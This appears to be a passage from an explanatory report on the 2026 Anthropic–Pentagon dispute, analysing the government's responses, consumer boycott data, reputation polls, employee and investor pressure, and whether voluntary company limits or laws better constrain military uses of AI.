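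The most definite loss is the Pentagon's classified work. In early September, Michael wrote that the Pentagon still regarded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Later that month, he said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. So Claude was still doing some classified work more than six months after the president ordered the government to stop using it.

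Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei held talks at the White House that the company called productive. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA began deploying the model. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the department was apparently using one Anthropic model while defending its decision to exclude the company as a danger.

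### New terms for every supplier

Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June that changes what later companies can promise. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that the memo forbids suppliers to disable, degrade or modify an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. Under the memo, agencies must bring in models from several suppliers, which makes any single refusal easier to work around, and Hegseth must update the policy on autonomous weapons.

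The rule against modifying a system could restrict technical safeguards in particular. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack, but if it tried to block a use it discovered in the field, an official could argue that the change degraded the system and needed permission. No such dispute has become public. The rule changes little for companies that rely on contract terms alone, because they already could not switch off a deployed model.

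The memorandum also bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes. This ban resembles Anthropic's limit but does not address Amodei's objection that the law itself is out of date.

Suppliers have a further reason to be careful. The memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. An official could read that phrase to cover repeated refusals. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the appeals ruling has left contractors unsure what might make them a supply-chain risk. A later president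 could revoke the memorandum in a day, but the ruling, if it survives the rehearing request, would give presidents of either party the same power over a company that refused them.

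## Can public opinion hold an AI company to its limits?

Voters can influence an AI company's decisions only through the people it depends on, namely its customers, staff and investors, the government agencies that buy from it, and the legislators who write its rules.

### Customers

Claude reached first place in Apple's US app rankings on Saturday 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's post and OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reported that some social media users were urging people to drop OpenAI's ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Americans deleted ChatGPT nearly four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. Downloads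 of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9%.

Day-to-day changes can exaggerate a backlash, since people probably use tools like ChatGPT less at weekends. ChatGPT had 13% fewer daily users in the United States that Saturday than the day before, but only 2% fewer than a week earlier.

Claude had also been climbing for a month, from 124th on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of briefs from Apptopia, another app-data firm, attributes the rise mainly to a better product and advertising. Its figures for the share of daily US users among leading chatbot apps allow a rough check.

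| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | nearly 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude's share grew about 2.6-fold in February, when the dispute was public for only the last few days, and 2.5-fold in March. The dispute therefore did not speed up Claude's growth, though it may have sustained a pace that would otherwise have slowed. ChatGPT lost about 3 points in March while Claude gained 6, so people leaving ChatGPT can account for only about half of Claude's gain. But the Pentagon deal, rather than a better product or more advertising at Anthropic, almost certainly explains why so many people deleted the ChatGPT app on one particular Saturday.

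The boycott of ChatGPT was brief. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). 9to5Mac reported that ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's ranking by mid-March. ChatGPT had passed one billion monthly users in May, and deletions were near their usual level by June, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*

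Claude's gain lasted much longer. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that worldwide visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed near 950 million a month from May to August. The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%. The dispute may have brought some of these users to Claude, but they presumably stayed because they found it useful.

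Rijo reports that only 0.46% of traffic came from paid links, but this does not rule out advertising as a cause. Someone who sees a television commercial and types in the address counts as unpaid traffic, and Huang reports that Anthropic's US advertising spending in the first quarter was almost 13 times what it was a year earlier.

These figures do not record anyone's party, so they cannot show whether Democrats arrived or Republicans left. They also exclude sales of model access to software developers, which bring in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue. Those customers include firms that work for the Pentagon, and some of these firms had more to fear from the supply-chain risk designation than to gain from Anthropic's popularity.

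### How long customers stay angry

Research on companies that take political sides suggests that most boycotts fade quickly, with a few costly exceptions. *The effects of CEO activism* (Hou and Poliquin, 2023) uses phone-location data to count visits to several large retailers after their chief executives called for wider background checks on gun buyers. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) studies the food company Goya, whose chief executive had praised Trump. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) examines Bud Light, which had worked with a transgender influencer, and *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) examines Tesla, which Elon Musk runs.

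| Case | Effect on customers | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers, gun control | Store visits down 3% overall, down 5% in the most conservative counties, unchanged in the most liberal | Gone within 10 weeks |
| Goya, praise for Trump | Sales up 22% overall and 56% in heavily Republican counties | Gone within 3 weeks |
| Bud Light, transgender influencer | Sales down 28% | At least 3 months |
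| Tesla, Musk's politics | Sales would have been 67% to 83% higher without it | Still growing after 2½ years |

According to UCLA Anderson Review, the retailers lost between $800 million and $1.1 billion, about 0.2% of Walmart's annual revenue. Liaukonyte says in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that boycotts usually follow a single news cycle and end within two or three weeks, unless customers have a very close substitute.

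Bud Light drinkers had a substitute on the same shelf. Shops and distributors then gave the brand less space, and sales began to fall further in Democratic counties too, according to an article in the Harvard Business Review. A high app ranking could similarly increase downloads, because it makes an app more visible to people who have never heard of the dispute.

The Tesla study had to separate anger at Musk from a general loss of interest in electric cars. It compared counties with more and fewer Democratic voters, before and after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and used other electric and hybrid cars as a check. In simplified form:

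partisan effect = (Tesla's change − rivals' change in Democratic areas) − (Tesla's change − rivals' change in Republican areas)

Suppose sales per 10,000 vehicles rise by 2 for Tesla and 10 for its rivals in Democratic areas, and by 5 and 6 in Republican areas. The effect is (2 − 10) − (5 − 6) = −7. The method assumes that, without Musk, Democrats' and Republicans' tastes for Tesla and for its rivals would have changed in parallel, as they had before October 2022. By this method, Tesla lost an estimated 1 million to 1.26 million sales.

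Musk offended the people most likely to buy his cars and spent two and a half years giving them new reasons to be offended, while OpenAI offended ChatGPT's users over a single weekend. An AI company that abandons a limit once can therefore expect a few weeks of trouble, unless it offends its core customers or keeps reminding people of what it did.

Hou and Poliquin found that opponents of a company's position reacted more strongly than supporters, so Anthropic might have expected to lose more Republicans than it gained Democrats. Its small user base probably protected it. Suppose a chatbot has 40 users among 1,000 Democrats and 40 among 1,000 Republicans. If its stand wins over 3% of the Democrats who did not use it and drives away half of its Republican users, it gains 29 people and loses 20. At the same rates, a chatbot with 400 users in each party would gain 18 and lose 200. Refusing the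 Pentagon would have been a much bigger commercial risk for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

### A reputation score from before the break

The most quoted evidence that Anthropic kept the respect of both parties is the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies. In May 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th, with average scores from Republicans and Democrats 1 point apart, while OpenAI ranked 68th. OpenAI's average score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

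The 1-point gap mostly reflects opinion from before the dispute, which is the main reason it is so much smaller than the gap in Change Research's March poll, in which 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. The ranking appeared after the dispute, but Harris collected the ratings from 13 February to 3 March, according to the methodology that Axios (2026) published, so 15 of the 19 days of interviewing had passed by the evening of Trump's post.

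Harris also asked people to rate a company's trustworthiness, character and prospects, not whether it should have obeyed the Pentagon. A Republican can admire Anthropic's products and still think it should have obeyed. Only people who said they knew a company rated it, about 325 for each. If roughly 110 came from each party and scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale (an assumption, since Harris does not give it), the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to be chance, but Anthropic's true gap could have favored either party by several points.

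OpenAI's gap probably reflects a wider change. Technology companies used to have better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans, and The Harris Poll says this has reversed. It links the reversal to worries about jobs and concentrated wealth and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. It compares AI with corporate diversity programmes, on which companies found they could not stay neutral. Yet Axios (2026) reports that the ten best-rated companies of 2026 had an average partisan gap of only 2.3 points, and quotes John Gerzema, the chief executive of Harris, calling the political centre "really hot". On the same assumption about the scores, sampling error alone would produce a gap of about that size between parties that agreed. The 2027 ranking will be the first to show whether the dispute left Anthropic with a partisan reputation.

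### Employees and recruits

Employees have the clearest success on record. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its staff objected. Employees tried again in 2026, when nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse to let AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing (Fortune, March 2026). Some also backed Anthropic in court, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

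On Monday 27 April more than 600 Google employees, many from its DeepMind research laboratory, sent a letter to Sundar Pichai opposing a classified contract. Google signed it the same day, at 4 p.m. according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Decoder reports that the contract allows Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. It also reports that legal experts do not think the contract's safety clauses are binding.

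Fortune (2026) described this in May as a decline in employees' power since Maven. The protest drew about a fifth as many signatures as in 2018. Google had also deleted its pledge a year earlier, and because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, refusing the work would have meant losing business to direct competitors. We can't tell from one well-known resignation whether a company's limits affect whom it can hire, which may matter more in the long run than any letter.

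### Investors and government buyers

A study described by the American Marketing Association (2020) found that investors reacted badly, on average, to corporate activism on issues that divide the parties. The study distinguishes this activism from ordinary corporate responsibility, such as charitable giving, which nearly everyone approves of. Anthropic's refusal to build machines that kill on their own looked more like ordinary responsibility until the president attacked it. Afterwards it looked like activism, although the policy was the same.

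Investors in an AI company also have to consider what the government might do to it. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, identified the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a difficulty for its planned stock market listing. An investor worried about this has reason to prefer a company that avoids fights with the government, regardless of public opinion on autonomous weapons.

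The government's influence as a buyer extends to companies that sell nothing to it directly. Amodei tried to limit this effect by explaining that the designation covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and that military contractors may still use it for other work (Anthropic's statement on where it stood with the department). Cautious contractors could still decide that dropping Claude was simpler than getting legal advice.

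Officials seem to mind a contract clause much more than a public promise. On 27 February, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) said OpenAI's proposed safeguards might meet the same objection as Anthropic's, that they gave a private company too much influence over government work. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours, on a contract that allowed all lawful purposes. A company can satisfy both its customers, who read its announcements, and the Pentagon, which reads the contract, by stating a firm red line in public and agreeing to a weak clause. The public can punish a company for breaking a promise only if someone outside the company can tell that it was broken.

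### Three arguments about what keeps a limit in place

A company risks little harm to its reputation by keeping a limit that most of the public supports, but it seems to risk almost as little by dropping the limit if few people notice. If four in five voters in each party want a human to make the final decision on lethal force, a company that insists on one should offend hardly anybody. This was probably true of Anthropic until late February. But OpenAI dropped its military ban in 2024 and Google deleted its pledge in 2025, when most Americans already opposed autonomous weapons. Few people knew about either change, and Gemini's share of daily US users doubled to about 25% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia.

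A partisan split could make it harder for a company to abandon its limits. After Trump's attack, Anthropic lost support among Republicans over its limits, but it gained admirers who knew it mainly for refusing and would have seen giving in as betrayal. Anthropic made retreat harder still by stating that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position (Anthropic). OpenAI tightened its contract after a weekend of complaints, which shows that this kind of pressure can work quickly.

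Public pressure can protect only the limits that people have heard of. Before the dispute became public, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military work, and there was no public protest because the talks were private. The pressure also depends on party leaders. If a Democratic president asked for the same access in 2029, many of Anthropic's admirers might start to see the request as reasonable. Danish voters changed their views in a similar way when their own party reversed its position on welfare.

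The most sceptical argument is that public opinion matters little because the state's buying power and the courts decide the outcome. The evidence mostly supports this argument on what the armed forces can do with AI. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and Google signed its contract over its staff's objections, two months after voters told pollsters they favoured limits set by companies.

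The sceptical argument explains Anthropic's case less well. The company kept its two limits despite a designation that it says cost it billions of dollars in business. It could do so because most of its income came from private customers, whose numbers were growing fast. Public opinion can therefore help a company survive a refusal, but it cannot make the refusal effective when other companies will do the work.

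### A promise or a law

A company can adopt or drop a voluntary limit in a day, but a law is far harder to make and, for the same reason, to undo.

| What changes | Voluntary limit | Presidential memorandum | Act of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's leadership | A new chief executive can drop it | No effect | No effect |
| The president | The government can stop buying from the company | The new president can revoke it | Stays in force, though the new president decides how strictly to apply it |
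| A party's position | The company may lose or gain customers | Supporters may stop defending it | Stays in force unless both chambers vote to repeal it or it expires |
| A rival supplier | The rival is not bound | Every supplier to the government is bound | Every supplier is bound, and so is the government |

The phone-records programme that Pew asked about in 2013 shows how a law can outlast party signals. Under Obama, Democrats had come to defend the programme and Republicans to criticise it. In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection of those records, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The presidency has changed parties three times since then, and the programme has not come back. The law is only part of the reason, because the NSA also gave up a narrower replacement after technical problems.

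Laws have weaknesses too. Some expire, as Section 702 did in June. A law limiting AI surveillance with a similar end date would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Officials can also read a law more broadly than voters expect, as happened with the secret orders behind the original phone-records programme.

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would turn both of Anthropic's limits into law. It would forbid the Defense Department to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or to let AI launch a nuclear weapon. Congress also spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to require a warrant before agents search Americans' messages collected under Section 702. An older proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have stopped agencies from buying Americans' personal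 data from brokers to avoid asking a court. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, with support from both parties, but the Senate did not.

A surveillance law looks easier to pass than a weapons law, because Republicans have their own grievances about surveillance and a majority of them opposed forcing companies to help analyse citizens' data. A weapons bill has broader support in principle, but it would need a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and a Democratic sponsor signals to Republican voters that the idea is a Democratic one. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, so the Democrats who won in November would have to reintroduce them.

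Researchers know little about whether a company's own stand helps such bills. *How Policymakers Respond to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023) reports two experiments on the question, run because earlier work had concentrated on consumers, investors and employees. The obvious risk here is that a bill known as Anthropic's would put off the Republicans it needs.

### Who elected the company?

The strongest objection to company limits is that Americans elect a president and a Congress, not chief executives such as Dario Amodei, to decide how to defend the country. If one chief executive can forbid surveillance that Congress has allowed, another can forbid something the country badly needs. The public is sympathetic to the general point. In Anthropic's own survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 47% thought holding companies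 legally liable for harm was among the best ways to make AI benefit humanity.

Yet in the February 2026 poll for ITIF, 53% preferred letting companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance over requiring them to give the military full access. Both answers make sense if people distinguish between making a rule for everyone and declining to take part. A company that refuses a contract leaves the government free to hire someone else, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon do that. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute defended Anthropic on similar grounds in an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, praising a company that stood up to the government to maintain "what it felt were its ethics and were its business choices". Google's agreement to adjust its safety filters on request was also a private choice, and voters had no more say in it than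 in Anthropic's refusal.

Company limits are also harder to defend because the public cannot inspect the rules a company applies to military work. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, does not govern the models it supplies to the Pentagon. The paper also credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation, told the Associated Press that she blamed both Anthropic, for exaggerating what the technology could do more than any other company, and the Pentagon, for dismissing staff who would have advised against unwise uses.

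The force of the objection depends on how easily the government can replace a supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a technical framework for keeping models replaceable and control with the state. If replacement is easy, the government loses some time and money when a company refuses, and it can hardly complain that the company has overruled the voters. If only one company could supply a capability the country needed, its refusal would amount to a veto, and it would be much better for elected legislators to set the limit by law. Anthropic had no such veto in 2026, because Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta were all willing to supply the armed forces.
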